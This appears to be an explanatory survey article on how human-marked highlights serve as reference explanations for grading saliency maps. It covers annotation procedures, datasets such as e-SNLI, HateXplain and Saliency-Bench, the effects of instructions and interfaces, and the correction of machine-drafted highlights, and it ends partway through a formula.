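# Human annotation as ground truth for evaluating model explanations and saliency maps

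## Saliency maps, highlights and the idea of a reference explanation

A saliency method scores each part of an input by how much it influenced a model's output. The parts are pixels or small patches in a photograph, and words or the word fragments (tokens) that language models process in a text. The scores for one input make up a saliency map, which software usually displays as a heatmap over the picture or text. Keeping only the highest-scoring parts turns the map into a highlight, a set of words or an image region marked as the evidence for the output.

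Different methods can produce different maps for the same input, so researchers need a way to grade them. A common way is to have people mark the evidence, treat their marks as the right answer, and measure how closely each map matches them. The human-made or human-approved highlight in this comparison is a reference explanation ("reference" for short), though much of the literature calls it the ground truth.

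### What a saliency method takes in and puts out

Every saliency method needs a trained model, one input, and the output to explain. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), an early study of image-recognition networks, includes a test photograph of a Pomeranian dog and a ball. The researchers slid a grey square across the photograph and recorded the probability that the network gave to the correct label at each position. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the network's top label became "tennis ball". Plotting these probabilities by position gives a saliency map, which has one number per location and in which the dog's face stands out.

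A perturbation method changes or removes part of the input and measures how much the output changes. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) does this for text by erasing a word and measuring the change in the prediction. A word's score can be negative if the model predicts better without it. For example, one network predicted the sentiment of the film-review line "a bravura exercise in emptiness" better once "bravura" was erased.

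Gradient methods replace the repeated trials with calculus. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a simple case. Let $S_c(I)$ be the model's score for class $c$ on image $I$. If that score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, $w^T I + b$, the size of each weight would be the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but in the neighbourhood of one particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, with weights

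$$w = \left. \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} \right|_{I_0}$$

The saliency of a pixel is the absolute value of the class score's derivative with respect to that pixel (for a colour image, the largest value across the colour channels). It measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly, and a single backward pass through the network gives the whole map. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) also explains Grad-CAM, a later variant that uses gradients to weight the feature grids of a late layer. Grad-CAM's maps are coarser and less noisy than the original saliency maps.

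Attention methods use the attention weights that many language models already compute, which set how much the processing of one word draws on each of the others. The simplest method displays those weights as the map. *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models* (2018) tried this on a network that predicts whether one sentence contradicts another, but the raw weights revealed little about the network's decision. The gradient of the decision with respect to the attention scores was more informative. For one pair of sentences, it highlighted the match between "is playing" and "taking a nap" as a main source of the prediction "contradiction".

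These methods are old for the field but still in use. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) computes plain gradients, two refinements of them, and an occlusion map made by blanking out patches of 12 by 12 pixels. The refinements are SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over 64 noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients, which accumulates it in 64 steps from a neutral baseline to the real image. The researchers chose the settings by looking at representative examples, so human judgment of what a good map looks like probably shaped these maps before anyone scored them.

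### Why a map is hard to grade

In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) trained three networks to judge the sentiment of film reviews and computed gradient maps for the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting." The map for one network put most of the weight on "I hate the movie". The map for another emphasised both "hate the movie" and "plot is interesting". The map for the simplest network, a standard recurrent model, emphasised only the second clause.

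The network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, though anyone who saw only that last map would guess that it had chosen positive. Li and colleagues then gave the network the second clause alone, which it confidently labelled positive. So it must have relied on the first clause in the full sentence, and the map did not show this. They attribute the failure to the first derivative being only a rough approximation of each word's contribution, which may not suffice when the model is highly nonlinear.

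Li and colleagues could catch the error because the sentence was short and divided clearly into two halves. Such a check is usually impossible because a network computes its output through a very large number of arithmetic operations, which contain no list of reasons to compare with the map. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that researchers can't directly observe the decision process, so they rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. An expert can't supply the missing reasons either. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it.

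Even the question "what did the network use?" can have more than one reasonable answer. Another photograph in the 2013 occlusion study shows a car with writing on it. The strongest feature in a late layer responded to the writing, but the classification was most sensitive to the wheel. A map of that feature and a map of the output would therefore mark different regions, and each would be accurate about what it maps.

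### How human highlights became the standard

For images, people had already drawn boxes around objects for recognition contests, and Simonyan and colleagues expected salient pixels to lie on the object. They turned their maps into boxes and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where their error rate was 46.4% against the winner's 29.9%, although their network had been trained only on image labels, without any boxes. They aimed to find objects and did not present the result as a measure of how well the maps explained the network. A network may need only a dog's face to recognise the dog, while a box covers the whole animal. Because a map might capture only the most distinctive part of an object, they first had to widen the salient areas with a colour-based segmentation step.

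In language processing, the practice grew out of a training technique. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) set out to train classifiers on fewer labelled documents. They reasoned that a person who labels a film review as positive or negative has already found the reasons and can mark them with little extra effort. They called the marked phrases rationales. They asked annotators to mark words and phrases that "would tell someone to see the movie", or not to see it, and said that annotators did not need to find every one. One of the three researchers marked 1,800 reviews this way, with an average of about 8.5 rationales in each.

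The training method used the rationales to build contrast examples. For each review $x$, the researchers made copies $v$ with one rationale deleted. They then trained a support vector machine (a standard type of classifier, here a linear one with weights $w$) under an extra constraint. For a positive review it reads

$$w \cdot x - w \cdot v \geq \mu$$

The classifier should be more confident, by a margin $\mu$, about the full review than about the copy that lacks a piece of the evidence. The method allowed violations but penalized them. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy on held-out reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

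Zaidan and colleagues collected highlights as hints for a learning algorithm, and described annotation as a noisy process that reflects the annotator's own decision procedure "imperfectly and incompletely". In a separate check, four annotators averaged between about 5 and about 11 rationales per review. Four phrases that one person marked as support for a positive label overlapped with phrases that another marked as support for a negative one. One of these phrases began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together".

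In another of their experiments, classifiers trained on the marked phrases alone did worse than classifiers trained on reviews with those phrases removed. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the highlights are short and leave less text to learn from. Still, it means that much of what a classifier could use lay outside the words a person had picked. This did no harm in 2007, since the method used the whole review, but it matters much more once the same kind of highlight is treated as the right answer in a test.

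That change was well under way by around 2020, the year of ERASER, a benchmark that scores models' highlights against human ones. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations for language tasks and found three uses for them: as extra training signal (the 2007 use), as examples from which models learn to produce explanations, and as a standard for grading models' explanations. Their list includes the 1,800 film reviews, along with highlights collected for quite different reasons. In one reading-comprehension dataset, sentences were originally marked so that its creators could check that each question needed more than one sentence to answer. Wiegreffe and Marasović also note that researchers disagree over the word "rationale", which some avoid because, unlike "highlight", it implies human-like intent on the part of the model.

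Researchers now routinely treat human annotations as reference explanations. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, states that annotators' marks in a hate-speech dataset "could serve as the ground-truth explanations". *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) tests whether removing parts of a language model makes its explanations less plausible. It measures plausibility against the work of four annotators, who each marked eight examples per dataset. Three of the eight were shared, and agreement on those was low for most of the datasets.

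### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg popularized, but did not coin, the terms the field now uses for what such a comparison might measure. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that many papers conflated the two, often without stating which one they were testing.

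An explanation can be convincing or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with a separate component that is trained on justifications written by people and writes one for each prediction. Its justifications will tend to sound right, but they are not guaranteed to describe how the system made the prediction. They think confusing the two properties is dangerous in practice. A judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, may be worst off, because the judge will believe that the explanation shows the model's reasoning.

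A saliency map can have either of the two properties without the other. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which introduces a new method for images, notes that a map may sit on the target object while the model exploits the surroundings. A faithful map may also land in the "wrong" place, because the model really does rely on context. In the film review example, suppose that annotators mark "hate the movie". The recurrent network's map, which puts its weight on the second clause, would score close to zero, and the low score would be correct because the network had used the first clause. But an accurate map of a different network that ignores the first clause would get the same low score.

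Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the model and loses information, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input where the explanation doesn't match the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore asked for measures of how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Later work has largely kept this framework. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both definitions and the graded view, and *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) organises its assessment of explanation methods for language models around the same two terms.

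Overlap with a reference explanation is an indirect measure of plausibility. Sun calls agreement with human highlights a proxy for plausibility. Nobody in such a test is asked whether the map is convincing. The test assumes that people find a map convincing to the extent that it resembles what they would have marked themselves. Researchers disagree about whether plausibility provides any evidence about faithfulness.

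### What "ground truth" means here

The term "ground truth" comes from remote sensing, the study of the earth's surface from aircraft and satellites. Hoffer (1971), in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, defines it as measurements and observations of the surface materials that the instruments are sensing. Hoffer's laboratory at Purdue University flew scanners over an experimental farm. When two plots of the same crop looked different on the imagery, the researchers hypothesized a cause and checked it with the agronomist in charge of the plots. Hoffer preferred the term "surface observations" and reported that "ground truth" had "fallen into disfavor", partly because errors in collection had sometimes made it false. But these errors concerned something a person could, at least in principle, go and look at.

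Machine learning borrowed the term "ground truth" for any set of answers used to train or test a system, including answers that are people's judgements. *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (Jaton, 2017) draws on two years in an image-processing laboratory that was building such a set for "saliency detection". Saliency had its older meaning there, referring to the part of a picture that draws the human eye. The first ground truth for this task on ordinary photographs dates from 2007. Its makers selected 20,840 pictures that seemed to contain a single salient object, had three people draw a rectangle around the object in each, and discarded the pictures on which the rectangles agreed too little, which left about 13,000. Jaton concludes that a database like this defines the problem that algorithms will later solve, and does not just record existing solutions.

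For that task, though, people are the right source, because asking or observing them directly measures what catches the human eye. A reference explanation is weaker evidence because it is supposed to show what moved a model's output, but annotators produce it by looking at the picture or the text, usually without any access to the model. *SVD-Fusion CAM* makes the same distinction, arguing that annotations can be ground truth for where an object is, but that no ground truth exists for attribution because the evidence a model relies on is internal.

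A score against a reference explanation therefore depends on a sequence of five human decisions, any of which can be wrong.

1. Someone writes task guidelines, the rules that say what counts as evidence for a label and how much of it to mark. For the film review, they might ask for the words that would put a reader off the film.
2. Annotators apply the guidelines. If they see no machine highlight first, the result is a from-scratch reference. If they start from a draft highlight that a machine has generated, and accept it, delete from it, add to it or resize it, the result is a corrected reference.
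3. Where several people have marked the same input, researchers combine their marks. One annotator may have chosen "hate" and another "I hate the movie", and some rule has to settle which words go into the reference.
4. A formula compares the saliency map with the reference and turns their overlap into a number.
5. Someone draws a conclusion from the number, about the saliency method, about the model, or about how useful the explanation would be to the people who have to rely on it.

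## How people mark reference explanations from scratch

Researchers first have to decide what annotators can mark. Wiegreffe and Marasović found that most text datasets let annotators mark anything from a single word to a sentence, while some allow only whole sentences or even paragraphs. For images, researchers usually choose between a box and a freely drawn region, which software stores pixel by pixel.

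The unit of text people mark limits how precise the reference can be. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), workers judged whether a web page was relevant to a search topic and pasted in two or three sentences that supported their answer. Such an excerpt shows where on the page the evidence lies but not which of its words matter, so it would be of little use for scoring a word-by-word saliency map.

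### Wording the question

Researchers want to know why an input has a certain label, but Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, points out that annotators need a more specific proxy question to answer this, and that datasets use different ones. Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, quote two instructions given to annotators of film reviews. Zaidan and colleagues asked for "the most important" words and phrases, while Sen and colleagues (2020) asked for "ALL words and phrases" that would suggest the review was positive or negative. Annotators must search the whole review to follow the second instruction, but can stop early under the first.

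Some researchers also set criteria for a good highlight and have people check each highlight against them. In *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), annotators saw a text with one segment hidden, along with the correct answer, and highlighted the words that supported that answer. Under the guidelines, highlights had to be sufficient (a person could find the answer from the highlighted words alone) and compact (no superfluous words). Annotators then rated each highlight from 1 to 3 for sufficiency and from 1 to 4 for compactness. To pass, a highlight had to average 3 for sufficiency, which required full marks from every rater, and at least 3.6 for compactness. Failed highlights went back for correction, and senior annotators scored them again.

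### Two text datasets: e-SNLI and HateXplain

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected highlights as a step towards written explanations for an existing set of 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise, a hypothesis and a label that shows whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The researchers recruited 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers saw both sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, and then wrote an explanation that reused at least half of those words. Each training pair got one explanation, and each validation or test pair got three.

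The interface enforced a different highlighting rule for each label. Workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise for an entailment pair, and at least one word in each sentence for a contradiction pair. For a neutral pair, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis.

For example, in one neutral pair, the premise describes a laughing child in a swing with a woman standing behind, and the hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing." The written explanation is that a child need not be a daughter and a woman need not be a mother. The interface let workers highlight "mother" and "daughter" but not "woman" or "child". A saliency map that marked all four words would lose points for "woman" and "child", even though the written explanation relies on them. Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that only the written explanation can justify a neutral label, and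 advise against using such insufficient highlights for evaluation.

Camburu and colleagues also graded 1,000 of the explanations by hand and found an error rate of 9.6%. The rate was 19.6% for entailment pairs, where workers often gave only one of several required reasons. The grading covered only the written explanations, so it gives little evidence about the quality of the highlights, which later researchers use to score saliency maps.

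*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) was designed from the start to include highlights. The researchers used lists of words to find 20,148 posts on Twitter and Gab, another social network. In a pilot, 621 Mechanical Turk workers each labelled 20 posts as hateful, offensive or normal, and named the group under attack. The researchers kept the 253 workers who classified posts accurately, but nobody tested how well they highlighted.

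In the main study, three annotators labelled each post and the majority label stood. Mathew and colleagues set aside 919 posts that all three labelled differently. If the majority label was hateful or offensive, two or three annotators then highlighted the words or phrases that could justify it. The researchers tried to have the original labellers do this but couldn't always, so some annotators justified a label that someone else had chosen and that they may not have agreed with.

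The average highlight covers about 5.5 tokens, while the average post in the dataset has 23.4. The three content words highlighted most often in hateful posts occur in 30% of those posts, and the three highlighted most often in offensive posts occur in 47% of those. The word lists used to find the posts probably contributed to this repetition. A saliency method that tended to pick out well-known slurs would often match the reference, regardless of what the model had used to make its prediction.

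Posts were labelled normal because they contained no abuse, so annotators had nothing to highlight as evidence for the label. Mathew and colleagues therefore gave every word in a normal post the same weight.

If a post's label is wrong, a highlight that justifies the label is wrong as a reference too. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that a new model disagreed with HateXplain's label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with experience in hate-speech detection reviewed these posts and judged 335 of them (56%) problematic. For instance, some posts labelled normal contained derogatory language about a group. The reviewers looked only at posts where the model had disagreed, so the 56% rate doesn't apply to the whole dataset. But those 335 posts alone make up 17% of the test sample.

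### Drawing, deblurring and eye tracking

For images, the most direct method is to give people a drawing tool. In *Saliency-Bench*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had five annotators draw on photographs to mark the regions they considered relevant to a classification, such as whether a scene was natural or urban. Other evaluators then reviewed the drawings.

*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) used a less direct method to build the VQA-HAT dataset. People saw a blurred photograph and a question about it. Rubbing a region with the mouse gradually sharpened it, and the sharpened regions became the reference. Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task and tested each by asking a second group to answer the question from the partly sharpened images.

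- In one version, people saw the blurred image and the question, and typed the answer themselves. The second group answered 75.2% of questions correctly. Asked how many players were visible, a person might sharpen two, answer "2" and never find the third.
- Another version also displayed the correct answer and told people to sharpen as little as possible while still letting someone else answer. Accuracy rose to 78.7%, close to the 80.0% that people achieved with the original photographs.
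- The last version added the full sharp photograph. Accuracy fell to 71.2%, although these annotators had the most information. Das and colleagues found the task counterintuitive, because annotators had to imagine someone who couldn't see what was in front of them.

Das and colleagues chose the version that showed workers the answer, and collected maps for about 60,000 question-image pairs from roughly 800 workers. This is one of the few collection methods whose designers tested whether people could answer the question from the marked regions. The test detects missing evidence better than unnecessary evidence, since sharpening the whole picture would also let the second group answer. The designers relied on the instruction, and on workers' wish to finish quickly, to keep the regions small.

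The maps also tend to put more weight near the middle of the picture. When Das and colleagues ranked locations by weight and compared the rankings, two people's maps for the same question had an average correlation of 0.62. An artificial map with all its weight in the centre had a correlation of 0.46 with people's maps, though it used no information about the picture or the question. One likely reason is that the people who wrote the questions tended to ask about large central objects.

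A mouse-drawn map still depends on what a person decides to mark. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *HSI*, recorded eye movements instead because they wanted something more objective. In a pilot study, 20 people looked freely at 160 images for five seconds each. In a later session, they saw the same images with a label such as "zebra" and typed an explanation of why the label fitted. Their gaze was more focused while explaining, and Yang and colleagues concluded that eye-tracking data from free viewing is a poor substitute for data from an explanation task. But the free viewing always came first, so familiarity with the images may account for part of the difference.

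For the final dataset, the Human Saliency Benchmark, 62 people did the explanation task, and two data scientists rated their typed explanations on a seven-point scale. People whose gaze ranged over more of the object tended to write better explanations (a correlation of 0.48 after controlling for English proficiency). Yang and colleagues therefore built the reference only from the 47 people in the "explorative" group and left out the 15 with a narrower gaze. The reference still depended partly on opinion, because the two raters' scores helped decide whose eye movements counted.

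They then trained a network to predict these gaze maps and used its predictions as the reference for ranking three saliency methods on new photographs that no person had looked at or marked.

### Object outlines used as explanations

All these methods are slow, and image researchers already have large collections of outlined objects. Saliency-Bench combines eight datasets that contain what Zhang and colleagues call ground-truth explanations. Most of the marks come from older datasets.

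| Dataset | What the classifier must tell apart | References | Origin of the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-XAI | Man or woman | 3,454 | New drawings by annotators |
| Environment-XAI | Natural or urban scene | 3,052 | New drawings by annotators |
| Disease-XAI | Lung nodule or none | 2,625 | Radiologists' outlines of nodules |
| Cancer-XAI | Pancreatic tumour or none | 281 | Outlines by a medical student, refined by a radiologist |
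| Security-XAI | Prohibited item or none | about 8,800 | Boxes from a baggage X-ray dataset |
| Pet-XAI | 37 breeds of cat and dog | 7,349 | Cut-outs of the whole animal |
| Action-XAI | 127 activities | 11,511 | Annotations from ACT-X, a dataset of explained activities |
| Object-XAI | 20 kinds of object | 4,318 | Cut-outs of the whole object |

Annotators drew about 6,500 of these roughly 41,000 references specifically for the benchmark. More than half of the total are outlines or boxes that people made to show where an animal, object or lesion was, not to explain a label. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this for the pets and objects, whose cut-outs they call "proxies for human explanation annotations". They reason that a person asked to explain the label would point to the animal.

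How good the proxy is depends on the classifier's task. When a classifier has to decide whether a scan contains a nodule, the nodule is the evidence, and its outline is a reasonable reference. A classifier that has to choose between 37 breeds probably needs the ears, face or coat, but the cut-out would be the same if the task were to tell cats from dogs. A map that correctly picked out the ears would cover only a small part of the cut-out. The security scans are marked with boxes, which also include some of what surrounds the prohibited item.

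### What changes when the instructions and interface change

Two groups of researchers have tested how much the procedure matters by having people mark the same texts under different conditions. Sullivan and colleagues recruited 332 people and gave them the same ten film reviews, 2,254 words in total. Participants labelled each review as positive or negative, then selected the words and phrases that supported the label. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one set of instructions and one version of the interface, and analysed 18 people per condition.

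The first phase compared six sets of instructions, including those of Zaidan and colleagues and of Sen and colleagues. One set asked only for phrases that would also signal the same sentiment in other reviews, and two suggested marking 10% to 20% of the words. The median share of words marked ranged only from 8.7% to 13.4% across the six sets, and the differences were not statistically significant. Individual participants differed far more. Under Zaidan and colleagues' wording, a quarter marked less than 8.8% of the words and another quarter more than 18.2%.

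The interface had a much larger effect. In most conditions, people could drag the mouse across a phrase to select it. When Sullivan and colleagues removed dragging, so that people had to click each word separately, the median share of marked words fell from 14.2% to 5.7%. It fell to 4.5% when "words" also replaced "words and phrases" in the instructions. In one review, all 18 people in each of these three conditions marked "worst" in the phrase "worst movie I have seen", but the number who marked the whole phrase fell from nine with dragging to three without it, and to one with the words-only instructions. A saliency map that marked only "worst" would therefore match one of these references for the same review well and another poorly.

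People agreed almost perfectly on the labels. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, was 1.0 for six of the ten reviews and at least 0.8 for the others. For the highlights it was only around 0.3. It rose to 0.38 in the words-only condition, probably because people no longer had to decide where a phrase ended.

In another phase, some participants also had to mark evidence for the opposite label. They found some in every review set, typically about 4% of the words. Under two of the three instructions tested, more than 70% of participants marked at least one word as evidence for both labels. In "not very interesting", for example, "interesting" can belong to the negative phrase and also count as a positive word. Ordinary references record evidence for only one label, so they omit the opposing evidence and any overlap.

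In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) asked three Mechanical Turk workers to mark the important words in each of 100 sentences from film reviews and 100 multiple-choice commonsense questions. When workers needed an approval rate of at least 80% on their past tasks, about 17% of the annotations for the commonsense questions had no marked words, although the instructions said that the researchers would reject these. When the required rate was 95%, only about 1.7% of workers submitted an empty annotation. But some workers at every approval level, and some with the site's "Master" qualification, marked only the first word or chose words at random. Wiegreffe and Marasović found a similar problem in an earlier collection of explanations for commonsense questions, where "rivers flow trough valleys" is the explanation for 529 different items, probably all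 from one worker.

Chiang and Lee then selected reliable workers by hand and varied the instructions. The table lists the average share of words these workers marked.

| Instruction | Film reviews | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mark each word that supports the answer | 36% | 32% |
| Mark each word that is critical for predicting the answer | 29% | 43% |
| Extract the parts that support the answer | 32% | 30% |
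| Extract the parts that are critical for predicting the answer | 38% | 36% |
| Extract the supporting parts, with examples of short highlights | 36% | 33% |
| Extract the supporting parts, with examples of long highlights | 45% | 38% |
| Mark each word whose removal would lower your confidence in the answer | 21% | 20% |

Swapping "word" for "part", or "support" for "critical", had no consistent effect, which fits Sullivan and colleagues' finding that rewording matters little. However, showing annotators examples of long highlights led them to mark longer ones. The removal instruction, which gave annotators a different question to answer, produced the shortest highlights on both sets of texts.

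These choices also affected the scores of saliency methods. On the film reviews, plain gradients agreed best with the human marks when workers had marked words that "support" the sentiment, but Integrated Gradients agreed best under the removal instruction. Someone comparing the two methods could therefore have reached opposite conclusions from the same maps, depending on the instruction. Across the seven instructions, agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.47 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.39 to 0.42 for plain gradients. The evidence is thin, with 100 sentences and one model, and the leading method did not depend on the wording in the same way for the commonsense questions.

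Readers of a benchmark often can't check for this. Chiang and Lee went through the seven datasets in the ERASER benchmark and found none that reported both its workers' qualifications and its detailed instructions.

### Supporting the label and changing the label

"Mark the words that support the label" and "mark the words without which the label would change" sound like the same request, but they can produce completely different references. Write $c(t)$ for a reader's confidence in the label after reading a text $t$. Let $x$ be the full text, $S$ the set of marked words, and $x \setminus S$ what remains when those words are gone. An instruction could ask for any of three things:

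- a sufficient highlight, where $c(S)$ is high, so the marked words are enough to justify the label;
- a comprehensive highlight, where $c(x \setminus S)$ is low, so no good evidence remains outside it;
- all the individually necessary words, meaning each word $w$ for which $c(x) - c(x \setminus \{w\})$ is large.

Suppose a film review contains the word "great" twice and expresses no other opinion. Wiegreffe and Marasović use a repeated "great" to show that one occurrence is a valid justification. So a sufficient highlight needs only one "great", while a comprehensive one needs both. The test for necessary words may find none, because the review still reads as positive if only one "great" is deleted.

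*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which reviews research on how people explain things, gives a similar example from biology. Either of two mutations is enough to make a beetle's wings grow longer at certain temperatures. The temperature is necessary, but neither mutation is, because the other would also have been enough. Someone who looks for necessary causes will name the temperature, even if they know which mutation was responsible.

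A word can also be necessary for a label without supporting that label on its own. Deleting "not" from "the story was not very interesting" reverses the sentiment, but "not" by itself supports neither a positive nor a negative label. An annotator who looks for support will probably mark the whole phrase.

The necessary part is even harder to define in pictures. Das and colleagues note that if a region containing the cat is enough to answer "What animal is present in the picture?", then every larger region around it is enough too. The smallest sufficient region isn't well defined in pixels, because people could usually still answer with some of its pixels blacked out at random.

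Most instructions have people mark supporting evidence, but few require them to mark all of it. This puts saliency methods that measure something else at a disadvantage. Under Chiang and Lee's removal instruction, for instance, people had to imagine something close to occlusion. On the film reviews, occlusion reached its highest agreement (0.34) under that instruction, but it scored the same under one of the vaguer wordings, and all three gradient methods scored higher. Matching the instruction to the method therefore helped very little in this experiment.

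Human highlights can also fail the tests that researchers apply to machine highlights. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) tested human highlights on trained models instead of human readers and found that the highlights are not necessarily sufficient or comprehensive. The paper calls this a contradiction in current practice, because a method can match human highlights more closely without doing better on either test.

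### Combining several people's marks

Suppose three annotators mark the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". One marks "hate", another "hate the movie", and the third "I hate the movie".

The union keeps every word that anyone marked, so the reference is "I hate the movie". It can only grow as more people take part, and one careless annotator can fill it with irrelevant words. A majority rule keeps "hate the movie", the words that at least two of the three annotators marked. Zhang and colleagues use a version of this for the lung scans, counting an area as part of the nodule if at least half of the radiologists included it. Averaging gives "hate" a value of 1, "the" and "movie" two thirds each, "I" one third, and the other words 0. The result is a soft reference, which records how many people chose each word.

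Mathew and colleagues average the highlights in HateXplain and then convert the averages into weights that add up to 1, so that they can train a model's attention to match them. They use the softmax function, which in its usual form turns the average $m_i$ for word $i$ into the weight

$$a_i = \frac{e^{m_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{m_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights concentrate on the marked words. In the example, lowering $\tau$ from 1 to 0.2 reduces the five unmarked words' share of the total weight from 38% to 2% and raises the share of "hate" from 21% to 69%. Mathew and colleagues tuned the temperature on held-out data and chose their settings by how well the classifier performed, so their "ground truth attention" partly reflects which settings worked best for their models. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) still uses these averaged highlights as the ground truth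 for explainability.

In many datasets there is little to combine. Each training pair in e-SNLI has highlights from one person, and Wiegreffe and Marasović list four datasets whose creators collected several highlights per input but released only one. The extra time that highlighting takes is probably a major reason. In Sullivan and colleagues' study, labelling and highlighting a review took about 2.5 times as long as only labelling it. The difference can be much smaller when workers are experienced and mark larger units of text. Kutlu and colleagues' experienced workers took 29 seconds to judge a web page and paste in an excerpt, compared with 27 seconds for the judgement alone.

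Sullivan and colleagues also measured how the number of annotators affects agreement between sets of instructions. For each set, they counted how many people had marked each word, then correlated the counts between sets. The correlations were between 0.91 and 0.95 with all 18 people per set, but fell to between 0.56 and 0.65 with three randomly chosen people per set, a common number in practice. Much of the apparent effect of instructions in a small dataset may therefore come from which three people marked the words. Adding annotators did less to remove the effect of the interface. Even with 18 people per condition, the counts from the two versions without dragging correlated with those from the standard version at only 0.76 to 0.84.

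## How machine-generated highlights are corrected against task guidelines

Annotators who correct a machine-generated highlight start by judging a draft, so ideally they only have to find and fix the machine's mistakes. Highlighting from scratch would require them to search the whole text or image for evidence. How much human judgement the resulting reference contains depends on what the annotators could change and how much they did change, but published descriptions often omit one or both.

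### The correction procedure

A full procedure has five steps, though few published projects describe all of them.

1. A machine drafts a highlight. The drafter can be a saliency method applied to the model under study, or a separate language model that reads the text and picks out the words that seem to justify the label.
2. An annotator compares the draft with the task guidelines. This means checking the marked parts for anything that doesn't count as evidence, and then the unmarked parts for evidence that the machine missed. The second check is easier to skip because nothing on the screen prompts it.
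3. The annotator accepts the draft, deletes parts of it, adds to it or resizes it. In an image, a region may cover the right object but extend too far. In a text, resizing means moving the start or end of a phrase.
4. A second person reviews the corrections and settles the doubtful ones.
5. If the guidelines don't cover a case, their author adds or rewords a rule, and the annotators recheck any earlier items that it affects.

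A second review can change many annotations. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) studies models that judge whether a document supports a statement. Two annotators read each model-written rationale and recorded whether the reasoning was correct and whether any point was debatable. When neither saw anything debatable, the researchers concluded that the original dataset label was wrong if both found the reasoning correct, and counted a model failure if both found it incorrect. They classed the remaining cases as ambiguous, unless an annotator had made a mistake. They ran another round of checks to catch such mistakes and revised 65 annotations in 106 cases. These annotators were judging written reasoning, but there is no obvious reason to expect fewer mistakes with highlights.

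### A worked correction

An example is the text "The plot drags but the acting is superb and moving", with the label "positive". Under the guidelines, the highlighted words should support the label. The machine's draft highlights are "plot", "acting" and "superb".

The annotator starts with the marked words and deletes "plot", because the reviewer complains about it. "Superb" is praise and "acting" is what the reviewer praises, so both stay. Among the unmarked words, the annotator adds "moving", which is praise the machine missed, and leaves out "drags", which supports the opposite label. The corrected reference is {acting, superb, moving}.

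If $D$ is the draft and $R$ the corrected reference, the record of edits is

$$D \setminus R = \{\text{plot}\}, \qquad R \setminus D = \{\text{moving}\}, \qquad D \cap R = \{\text{acting, superb}\}$$

The edit rate depends on what is counted. The annotator changed the highlighting of 2 of the text's 10 words, removing one of the three words highlighted in the draft and adding one of the three in the final version. Counted by text, the edit rate is 100%, because the draft was edited. A published edit rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

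"Acting" is a doubtful case. It names what the reviewer praises, but it would fit a negative review just as well, and a second annotator might delete it. The phrase "words that support the label" doesn't settle whether to keep it. If a rule such as "mark the thing praised together with the praise" were added to the guidelines, annotators would have to recheck earlier reviews in which they had left such words out. If a rule asked for whole phrases, they would have to resize the highlight, perhaps to "the acting is superb and moving". The annotator may also have kept "acting" only because it was in the draft. This would be an instance of anchoring, the tendency of a suggested answer to influence a person's judgement.

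### Using errors to revise the guidelines

Annotators usually discover gaps in the guidelines one dispute at a time. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Goldsmith*, automated part of this work for tasks such as marking the names of people and places. Their system starts with a short description of the task and 15 examples that experts have annotated. A language model annotates the examples by following the description, and the system measures its errors. For marked spans of text, the main part of the error is

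$$L_B = \frac{\alpha_{\text{miss}}\,\dfrac{|G \setminus P|}{|G|} + \alpha_{\text{extra}}\,\dfrac{|P \setminus G|}{|P|}}{\alpha_{\text{miss}} + \alpha_{\text{extra}}}$$

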